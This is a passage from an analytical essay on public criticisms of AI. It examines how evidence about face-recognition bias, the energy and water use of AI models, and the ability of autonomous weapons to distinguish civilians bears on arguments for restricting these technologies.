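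None of this measured face recognition. A gender classification program sorts one photograph into categories chosen by its makers, whereas a recognition program compares two photographs without using categories. Buolamwini and Gebru understood the difference and asked for further research on identification and verification, but many people who cited them overlooked it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that two studies of gender classification had become standard evidence against the accuracy of face recognition, which neither study had tested. Their objection was an undercutting defeater, because it removed some of the evidence that face recognition was biased without showing that it was fair.

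Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, then supplied better evidence for the same conclusion. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, using mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at the border. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In one-to-one matching, they were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that a developer's choice of training photographs matters.

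The one-to-many results were more mixed, and critics and manufacturers both found support for their views in the study. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reposted a summary in which NIST reported more false positives for African American women and warned that such errors could lead to false accusations. But Grother and colleagues detected no difference between groups in false positives for one-to-many algorithms from six developers. They used no pictures from surveillance cameras, so their test could not show how any of the algorithms would perform on such pictures.

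### How bias came to lead the case for bans

The best-known demonstration came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which in 2018 ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition program. The program matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% rather than the 99% it recommended for police work, and that the mix of faces in the mugshot gallery might explain the racial pattern. The ACLU replied that a product this inaccurate on its default setting was dangerous. Both had a point about the technology, but the ACLU's was easier to grasp, since anyone can see what is wrong with mistaking a member of Congress for someone who has been arrested.

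Minneapolis's ordinance on face recognition includes a finding that the technology is less accurate on women and people of colour. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year. Microsoft said that it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not start until there was a national law. By January 2024 more than 20 jurisdictions had halted most or all police or government use, according to the ACLU's *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a submission to the federal government. The ACLU thought that fear of worsening racism in policing had motivated many of the bans.

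Critics were already objecting to surveillance before face recognition became more accurate. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using the technology, citing both racial injustice and the prospect of continuous government monitoring. Even "Gender Shades" listed both false positives and unwarranted searches as threats to civil liberties, and cited an estimate that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans.

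The ACLU called police face recognition dangerous "both when it fails and when it functions". Police may arrest the wrong person if the program makes a mistake. A  program that works can record who went to a clinic, a mosque or a demonstration without anybody stopping them or asking their name, and people who know this may stay away. This second harm depends on accuracy, because a program that kept confusing people would be a poor tool for following dissidents. Greater accuracy therefore answers the objection about mistaken arrests but strengthens the objection to surveillance. People can object to surveillance in principle, although a law could limit the harm by restricting what police may do. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have also had to choose between objecting to a machine's mistakes and objecting to its use.

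"Racial injustice" covers two concerns. The first, that the program makes more mistakes about Black people, depends on the premise. The second is that police use it mostly on Black people. The ACLU pointed out that all 129 searches by Detroit police in 2020 were for Black people, and cited research linking police use of face recognition to larger racial gaps in arrests. A program that made no mistakes would not change whom the police decide to look for, so the concern about race depends only partly on the premise.

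### What better algorithms changed

Defenders of face recognition replied within weeks of the NIST study. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, emphasised the algorithms whose error rates showed no detectable difference between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* added that nobody could have removed the bias if it were inherent in the technology. That is a good argument against anyone who thought bias inevitable, because a single fair algorithm would refute them. It also suggests that unequal error is an objection to face recognition only as long as the inequality persists.

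But a police force uses one algorithm, which may not be one of the good ones. Grother and colleagues concluded that the owners of a system need to know how their own algorithm performs. The argument also depends on the search having a threshold, and in many investigations it doesn't. The program instead returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for somebody to look through. Michigan's state police, for example, had set theirs to return 243. Without a threshold, every search for a person who is not in the gallery produces false candidates, whichever algorithm is used. Grother and colleagues wrote that in such searches, differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives are "immaterial", and that what matters is how people respond to the list.

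Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025 the lowest error rates in NIST's tests fell by a factor of three for one-to-one matching and by a factor of five for searches of mugshots. On mugshots, the best one-to-one program of March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. The claim that face recognition simply doesn't work is no longer justified.

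The gaps between groups have not closed in the same way. If a program's error rates fall from 4% for women and 2% for men to 2% and 1%, the absolute gap halves, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. Among the ten best programs in NIST's 2025 figures, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. With the top program, they were 358 times as common for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one comparison in 50 against one in 15,000). The federation warns that such extreme ratios rest on small samples and that wrong labels on visa photographs may inflate them. One manufacturer's chief scientist told the federation's researchers that his company finds a racial difference of about a factor of 1.5 in practice. Some developers, including Toshiba and Idemia, have reduced their relative gaps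 over the years, while other developers' gaps have grown.

Poor images are the biggest difficulty. The best program missed one true match in 500 when tested on mugshots, but one in 30 on pictures from an unattended kiosk, and a security camera at night takes much worse pictures than a kiosk. Researchers have no large collection of surveillance pictures with known identities, so nobody can say exactly how large the racial gap is in the cases that matter most. The federation argues that a large relative gap on good pictures may predict an equal or larger one on bad pictures, where errors are common enough to do harm. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement, though there is some evidence that gaps widen as matching gets harder.

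More accurate programs can also produce more mistakes in total, because people use them more. If the rate of false alerts halved while police scanned three times as many faces, the number of people wrongly stopped would rise by half.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error in at least nine documented cases. Most of those arrested were Black. In 2024 the ACLU wrote that every known victim was Black, but that is no longer true. Police have since released a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

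The programs in these cases suggested the wrong person, but police conduct also contributed to the wrongful arrests. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police later admitted steering the victim towards choosing him. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft without checking his alibi. Their only witness worked for the store's insurance company and had seen only the poor video that police already had. Detroit police also held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. In another investigation, a detective's picture of the suspect was too poor to search, so he used a photograph of Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

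The ACLU describes how a wrong face recognition match can taint the eyewitness identification that is supposed to check it. The program picks out someone who looks like the culprit, and police put that person's photograph in a line-up with five others. A witness who remembers the culprit's face will choose the lookalike. A New Jersey appeals court observed that a line-up built around a mistaken match would "leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". A more accurate algorithm would help if the culprit's photograph is in the database, but if it isn't, a larger database makes a convincing lookalike more likely.

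Police forces usually tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks even though the search request form carried a warning in capital letters that a match was not probable cause. New York's police department has some of the more detailed rules in the country and a specialist unit that reviews matches, but its officers still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. Human reviewers can't reliably catch the program's mistakes, because people struggle with the same difficult pictures and are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own.

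The concern about wrongful arrest is therefore partly dependent as well. Better matching should prevent some arrests, while others would need better policing.

### Bans repealed and narrowed

Several of the American bans were later changed. Vermont stopped police from using face recognition in 2020 but made an exception the next year for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the mayor and the police persuaded the city council to allow searches in investigations of violent crime. In both places, legislators decided that some crimes were serious enough to justify using the technology, and nobody had to show first that the bias had gone.

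The concern about race had not been refuted. The ACLU quotes reporting from 2023 that nearly every face recognition search by New Orleans police over most of a year was for a Black person. The concern about surveillance soon arose too. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for two years, a use that the 2022 rules did not appear to permit.

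Virginia is the clearest example of a state that made police use of face recognition depend on accuracy. A 2021 law barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, which came in 2022. The 2022 law required an algorithm that had found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST evaluation, with "minimal" variation in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. It also banned police from using face recognition to track an identified person through public places in real time. Legislators thus addressed the two objections separately, setting a technical standard to limit errors and banning the most worrying kind of surveillance.

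The technical standard is weaker than it sounds because a true-match rate only measures how often the program finds the right person when that person is in the gallery. It leaves out how often the program picks out an innocent person when the culprit is missing, which is how wrongful arrests begin. The ACLU, criticising a similar proposal in California, cited an algorithm that found more than 98% of true matches under some test conditions but falsely matched Black men over three times as often as white men.

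Many restrictions have survived. San Francisco and Boston still ban police from using face recognition, Montana and Utah require a warrant, and Maryland allows searches only for specific serious crimes and requires police to tell the defence about any search. Detroit police now need evidence beyond a face recognition match before they can put someone in a line-up. This rule directly addresses how the arrests happened and would be worth having no matter how accurate the algorithm became.

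### Britain expands live recognition

In Britain the argument has mainly been about police cameras in the street. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (February 2026) that an intrusive technology had spread through police forces and businesses without any specific legislation.

The group's director, Silkie Carlo, was already challenging London's Metropolitan Police in court with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had detained in 2024 after the system mistook him for someone else. Despite that error, Thompson and Carlo mainly argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim, finding that the policy complied with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly (Local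 Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). The judges said that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*).

The judgment is limited in scope. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026) explains that Thompson and Carlo did not claim that live facial recognition was unlawful in itself, so the court did not need to decide whether it was. Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) also notes that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions open. The claimants planned to appeal.

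On 4 November 2026 the government announced its plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). They consisted mainly of new safeguards, and followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of live recognition vans. The announcement describes a new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias", but only in relation to *retrospective* recognition, meaning searches of stored pictures after an event. It says only that the algorithm in the live recognition vans has been independently tested, and gives no result. The safeguards address different concerns, and the investment in vans addresses none:

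| Measure | Concern it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm for retrospective searches | Wrong and unequal matches | Whom police choose to search for, and what they do with a match |
| Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Unequal errors | Performance on poor pictures, unless the tests include them |
| A rule that use must be proportionate and based on intelligence | Indiscriminate scanning | How strict the rule will be |
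| A watchdog that can seek a court injunction against a police force | Police power without outside control | The watchdog's budget and its powers to inspect |
| Earlier investment to triple the number of vans | None of them | More scanning of people whom police do not suspect |

The proportionality rule is the only measure aimed directly at surveillance. It would allow live recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Officers in the middle of a large city could believe this on almost any day, so the rule will not restrict much unless the detailed code requires more.

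The Home Office's own examples show why accuracy cannot settle the debate over police face recognition. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking the conditions they were under. The system had also correctly identified the other 79. Whether those stops were justified, as many readers will think, depends on how far police should be able to use a crowd scanner to check on people who are allowed to be there, which accuracy tests do not measure. The department also credits static cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests over six months, and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are a benefit, but the announcement gives no comparison with similar areas, so it does not show that the cameras caused the fall in crime.

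Another expansion had come a few days earlier. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents that provide for live recognition in administrative immigration enforcement, where people on the watchlist need not be suspected of a crime. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that incorrect records could lead officers to stop people who have the right to be in the country. Even a perfect algorithm would not prevent this, because it would correctly match a face to an incorrect record.

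### Whether the surveillance objection was answered

Campaigners still object to face recognition as a form of surveillance. In November 2026 British civil liberties groups were calling live recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", as TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported. *I oppose facial recognition*, a petition from Liberty, another British campaign group, asks for a ban on live police use. It does not mention error rates, so better accuracy would not make it out of date.

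No one has shown that the objection is mistaken, either. Officials mostly accept that live recognition interferes with people's rights, but argue that catching criminals can justify it. In its December 2025 consultation paper, the Home Office wrote of weighing individual rights against the seriousness of the harm the police are trying to prevent. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was blunter in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He said that these technologies "conflict directly with fundamental human rights", but supported the planned law because it could control the conflict.

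The government has therefore rejected the demand for a ban because it decided that the benefits justify the intrusion. "Outvoted" is close to the truth, although Parliament had not yet received the bill when Webster wrote on 17 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its formal response to the consultation, cites public support for specific legislation. Public support is a good reason for a government to act, but it is a weaker answer to people who fear that police will watch unpopular protests, since rights of assembly exist partly to protect unpopular people.

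Other parts of the objection may be addressed. Big Brother Watch complained that there was no specific law, and there may soon be one. Liberty wants a ban but lists the limits it would want without one, including independent approval before each use, watchlists confined to serious purposes, and 14 days' public notice. The November announcement includes none of these, although the later code of practice could.

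Governments in the United States have responded differently to the objection to surveillance. San Francisco still accepts it, New Orleans overruled part of it because of violent crime, and Virginia wrote some of it into law while allowing searches of stored photographs. Each decision was a political judgement about police power, and better scores in NIST's tests could not have settled it.

Putting bias first gave the critics measurements, identifiable victims and an argument that people with no objection to police cameras could accept. It also pushed developers to improve. But it let governments present a better algorithm as an answer to all the critics' objections. The ACLU saw this risk and warned that a "fixation" on test scores could obscure other harms. Webster lists questions the British plan leaves undecided, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who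 will judge whether a particular use is acceptable.

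## Energy and water use

The environmental case against AI also relied on striking measurements. People heard that training one model was as bad for the climate as five cars, and that a chatbot used a bottle of water to write an email. The shared premise was that each model or query uses a startling amount of energy or water. This seemed to support claims that casual use of chatbots was wrong, that AI was speeding up climate change and that data centres were draining local water supplies. But some of the best-known figures were wrong or misquoted from the beginning, unlike the early tests of face analysis, which were sound when researchers published them, before the technology improved.

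### The 284-tonne search

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the carbon emissions from training several language models. Their largest estimate was for a neural architecture search at Google, an automated procedure that trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one.

The search had taken 979 million training steps. A well-known model, the large version of the Transformer, took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At that rate the whole search would have taken 274,120 hours. Strubell and colleagues multiplied this by the power the machine drew (1.515 kilowatts), by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the average emissions of American electricity (0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour):

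274,120 × 1.515 × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

They compared this with the lifetime emissions of an average car, 126,000 pounds including fuel, which gave rise to the five-car comparison. Their table listed the search under the heading "Training one model", and the press reported its emissions as those of training a single model. But developers don't repeat the search every time they train a model. In the same table, training the large Transformer once emitted 192 pounds, less than a three-thousandth of the search's emissions. The 2021 paper on stochastic parrots then made the 284-tonne figure widely known in AI ethics.

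The correction came from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search, so they could replace each assumption with what had actually happened:

| Assumption in 2019 | What Google did | Emissions divided by | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate was as big as the large Transformer | Tested ideas on a smaller model | 2.3 | 122 |
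| Each training step used a batch size of 32,768 | Used a batch size of 4,096 | 8 | 15.2 |
| Nvidia P100 chips | Used its own chips, which did more work per watt | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Data-centre overhead of 58% | Had an overhead of 10% | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The local electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so it barely changed the estimate. The corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes is 1/88 of the original, or about the emissions of three passengers flying round trip between San Francisco and New York.

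Only the first two rows correct a mistake about the search itself, and together they account for a factor of about 19. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the necessary details were scattered across several parts of Google's paper. The other two rows concern a different question. Strubell and colleagues had labelled their estimate as being for P100 chips, and had left the entry for Google's chips blank because no information on their power draw was public.

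The correction also covered only one search, so it did not show that training large models was clean. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they had discredited. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, within a year of the original estimate.

Strubell and colleagues had used their figures to argue that researchers should report training times, design more efficient models and share publicly funded computers with universities that could not afford their own. None of these proposals depended on the 284-tonne figure. Patterson and colleagues endorsed the first two and added that cheaper training would let more people take part in research.

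### A bottle of water

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3 consumed 500 ml of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. They counted water that evaporates on site, mostly in the towers that cool a data centre, and more that evaporates off site, at the power stations that supply its electricity and from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. They left out the water used to make the chips because they had too little data.

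"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" assumed that a response took 0.004 kilowatt-hours, based on a rough figure OpenAI had published for generating a page of text. Microsoft's American data centres evaporated an average of 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour on site, or 2.2 ml per response. Generating the electricity evaporated another 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 14.7 ml per response including the data centre's 17% energy overhead. The total is 16.9 ml per response, or about 30 responses per 500 ml bottle, with electricity generation accounting for 87% of the water.

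In 2024 *The Washington Post* published a much higher figure, 519 ml of water for a 100-word email. Deseret News (2026) traced the figure to a calculation by Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors. Ren now says the figure does not describe today's AI, and that no single number could, because models differ so much and companies reveal so little about them.

Three companies published figures of their own in 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported on Google's Gemini assistant and collected the statements by OpenAI and the French company Mistral:

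| Figure | Energy | Water | Water counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, medium-length response (Li and colleagues) | 4 Wh, before overhead | 16.9 ml | On site and for electricity |
| ChatGPT, 100-word email (*The Washington Post*) | – | 519 ml | On site and for electricity |
| ChatGPT, "average" query (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 ml | Not explained |
| Gemini, median text prompt (Google) | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | On-site cooling only |
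| Mistral, response of about 300 words | – | 45 ml | A life-cycle assessment |

Google's figure of five drops of water per Gemini prompt is about 65 times smaller than the 16.9 ml for GPT-3, but it leaves out the water evaporated in generating electricity. At the American average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the 0.24 Wh for a prompt would evaporate another 0.75 ml, bringing Google's total to about 1 ml. Most of the gap remains because a Gemini prompt used far less electricity than Li and colleagues had assumed for GPT-3. Elsworth and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient models and partly to *batching*, in which a chip processes many people's prompts together. Some earlier tests had run prompts one at a time.

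Google's figure excludes training, and because it is a median, a small number of very demanding prompts hardly affects it. Those prompts can use far more energy than ordinary ones. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives about 0.3 Wh for an ordinary query to OpenAI's GPT-4o and over 33 Wh for a long prompt to o3, a model that writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers. An agent that works on a task for hours may use much more. The evidence rules out the claim that an ordinary email uses a bottle of water, but the five-drop figure doesn't apply to every use of AI.

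The older figures still circulate. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), published in September, repeats the estimate of one bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses without mentioning that the estimate is for a model from 2020.

### The data centre in Cerrillos

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) contained a larger error. It said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. The writer Andy Masley questioned the number, and Hao (2025) published a correction in December.

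A Chilean government document had given the town's water use in litres, but the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). With the right units, the 88,000 residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could draw 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. That is about 4.5% more than the residents used, so the corrected sentence says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population". Hao accepts that a quick check would have caught the error. The original figures implied that each resident used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass.

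Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. He and Hao still disagree about what to compare. Hao uses the most water Google would have been allowed to take, whereas Masley says that data centres use on average only about 20% of their allowance. Hao replies that there is no agreed discount for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres. Hao's figure is reasonable for deciding how much water to promise a company, but Masley's is a better estimate of how much the company would use.

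Hao also corrected a sentence about AI's global water use. It said AI would "consume" 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, but Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw that amount. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw. The projection for water consumed, which evaporates or is otherwise lost to the area, was 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about an eleventh as much.

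The campaign in Cerrillos did not depend on the thousandfold figure. Undark (2025), in an article first published by *WIRED*, reports that Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider how climate change might affect the local aquifer. Chile was approaching its fifteenth straight year of drought.

### Small queries and large totals

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the IEA projected that this would double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment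 By 2030* (2026). People who learn that a query uses 0.3 Wh sometimes conclude that AI's electricity use cannot be a serious problem, but the per-query figure does not measure total use.

The small figure for each query and the large one for data centres can both be right. At 0.34 Wh per query, someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a television for 12 hours. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025, which at the same rate comes to 0.31 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres used. Most of the electricity data centres use therefore goes to other things, including training, heavier kinds of AI work, and ordinary services such as streaming films and processing card payments.

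Longer requests and automated use could drive the growth. Three quarters of the projected increase is about 386 TWh a year. To use that much on queries of 0.34 Wh, every person on Earth would have to send about 375 a day. At 33 Wh per request, as with the long prompts to o3, four a day would be enough. Software could send many of these requests, rather than people typing them.

The same is true of water. At 519 ml each, 2.5 billion queries a day would consume 1.3 billion litres. At OpenAI's figure of 0.3 ml, they would consume 750,000 litres. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 10 million litres a day. A town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know how much water the whole building will use, which can't be worked out from a per-query figure alone.

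Efficiency gains do not guarantee that total energy use will fall, either. Google's energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, while the company's electricity consumption continued to grow. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues pointed out that the "long-feared explosion" in data centres' energy use had not happened, since computing capacity had risen by 550% from 2010 while energy use rose by only 6%. That was a fair reply to the alarm of the time, but demand may now double in five years, so optimists who still cite those figures are also relying on a weakened premise. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) made a prediction only about training, and only if the whole field adopted best practices.

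The IEA's projection could also prove wrong. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres for more than 25 years, told Deseret News that the boom reminds him of the dot-com bubble, after which 97% of the new fibre-optic network lay unused.

### Which concerns used the wrong figures

| Concern | Main support | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Individual guilt about using chatbots | Energy and water per query | Dependent |
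| Total emissions | Total electricity use and how power companies generate it | Independent, unless the critic multiplied up a figure per query |
| Strain on local grids and water | The size and location of each data centre | Independent, apart from the comparison in Cerrillos |
| Who bears the costs | Bills, tax breaks, pollution and who lives nearby | Independent |
| Corporate disclosure | The public's need for information that only companies have | Independent |

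Guilt about ordinary chatbot use was based almost entirely on wrong figures, and it should have ended when they were corrected. Masley told *WIRED* that people at parties would criticize him for using ChatGPT because of the energy and water it uses. Anyone who still makes this criticism over a few text questions has no good reason to. Molly Taft, the *WIRED* reporter, suspects that such people really object to a culture that has made AI part of everyday life. They may have a point, but they would need to argue for it separately.

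The concern about total emissions is much better supported. Food & Water Watch (2026), an American campaign group that wants a moratorium on new data centres, bases its argument on totals and on the sources of power. It reports that American data centres get over 40% of their energy from natural gas and 15% from coal, and that their energy demand in Virginia rose by 30% in one year. This objection is contingent, because enough clean electricity would answer it.

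Using water does more harm where water is scarce, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that all American data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. That figure rebuts the claim that data centres are drying out the United States, but not the concern that they strain towns whose wells are already low. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites research finding that the West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for about 70% of the industry's water footprint when adjusted for scarcity. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told *WIRED* that there was no national crisis in the near term, but that AI data centres would be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

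A company can reduce a data center's use of local water by cooling it with air, but that takes more electricity. Koomey warns that generating the extra power may evaporate more water than air cooling saves. The local area would still benefit if the power station were somewhere wetter, so the right choice depends on where water is scarce.

Effects on electricity grids also vary by region. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) expected that share to reach 10 to 15% within a couple of years. The expert also said the growth was keeping open fossil-fuel plants that were due to close.

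The concern about who bears the costs never depended on the figures per query, but it relies on other factual claims. Opponents often say that data centres push up household electricity bills, and this claim is weaker than many people think. Deseret News describes three studies that mostly disagree with it. Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California attributed an increase of between 0.007% and 0.08% to data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no major effect in most areas between 2019 and 2025. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found that data centres had generally not raised rates, except in PJM, the grid that runs from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. Residents of that region have better grounds for complaint than those in Utah, where by law power for data centres must not raise residents' costs. The studies don't address other complaints about cost,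 such as the tax breaks that states grant in return for jobs that may never appear.

### Exaggeration and secrecy

Masley has become the best-known advocate of the view that critics exaggerated the environmental case. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he argues that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources. He relies mainly on comparisons. Producing one hamburger takes more than 400 gallons of water, and Arizona, which is building data centres rapidly, has over 370 golf courses. Someone who gives up chatbots to save water but keeps eating beef has badly misjudged what matters. The wrong figures also drew people's attention to their own chatbot use and away from decisions about where to build data centres.

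The comparisons are valid but limited, because a hamburger's water comes from many farms, while a data centre's may come from one aquifer. Masley's argument therefore works well against individual guilt but poorly against the objection about local water supplies. It also does not answer Koomey's question of whether the service is worth the resources, which people answer differently for golf, beef and AI.

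Critics reply that companies caused the errors by keeping the real numbers secret. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues make this charge in the title of their 2025 paper, *Misinformation by omission*. Good evidence supports it. Strubell and colleagues lacked the power figures for Google's chips, and Ren still does not know what happens inside ChatGPT. In 2022 an Oregon city spent months in court trying to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, *The Oregonian*, arguing that it was a trade secret. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026) reports that developers plan many data centres in secret, and that 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area. Even Patterson and colleagues, the Google researchers who corrected the early figures, urged researchers in 2022 to publish emissions figures themselves, writing that outsiders' estimates for papers that left them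 out had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000.

But secrecy does not explain every error. Hao's figure for Cerrillos came from a public document with the wrong units, and Google's figure was also public. Li and colleagues had clearly explained the difference between withdrawing and consuming water. The journalists who confused a search with a single training run could have checked the original paper. Similar errors keep appearing. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, roughly estimated that a proposed data centre and its gas power plant would warm part of one valley by 2 to 5°F during the day and by more at night, but a local mother had heard that the project would warm the whole state by five degrees.

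These errors strengthen the demand for disclosure because they show what happens when outsiders have to guess. Companies have only partly met that demand. Google began publishing its data centres' water use after the Oregon case, but according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, fewer than a third of operators measure how efficiently they use water. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review published in November, finds only five studies that reported water use or the efficiency of the whole facility. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds the companies' recent figures more realistic than earlier estimates but says confidentiality still limits them.

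Companies also choose what to count. Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 per prompt includes a credit for the clean energy the company buys, which lowers the emissions counted for its electricity from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without that credit, the figure would be about three times as high. Elsworth and colleagues disclose the credit, so readers can recalculate the figure without it. OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not say what an "average" query was or whether the figure included training.

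## Autonomous weapons and the ability to tell civilians from soldiers

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. They have other objections, but this shared premise has usually come first. It has held up better than the claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water per email. In 2019 the political scientists Rosert and Sauer, who accepted the premise and wanted a ban, warned the campaign in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* not to rely on it so heavily. They argued that better technology might one day answer the objection, and that campaigners should lead with human dignity instead.

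An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets by itself after someone switches it on. It attacks when what its sensors detect matches a stored *target profile*, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It does not have to use AI. The definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers even landmines. A drone that steers itself is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot picks each target.

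### The principle of distinction

The *principle of distinction* in international humanitarian law, the law that governs how armies fight, requires armies to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives details that make the rule harder to apply. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An attacker who is unsure whether somebody is a civilian must assume they are.

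The law also prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Rosert and Sauer describe three ways a weapon can be indiscriminate: soldiers cannot aim it at a specific military target, its effects spread beyond the target, or armies typically don't aim it even though they could.

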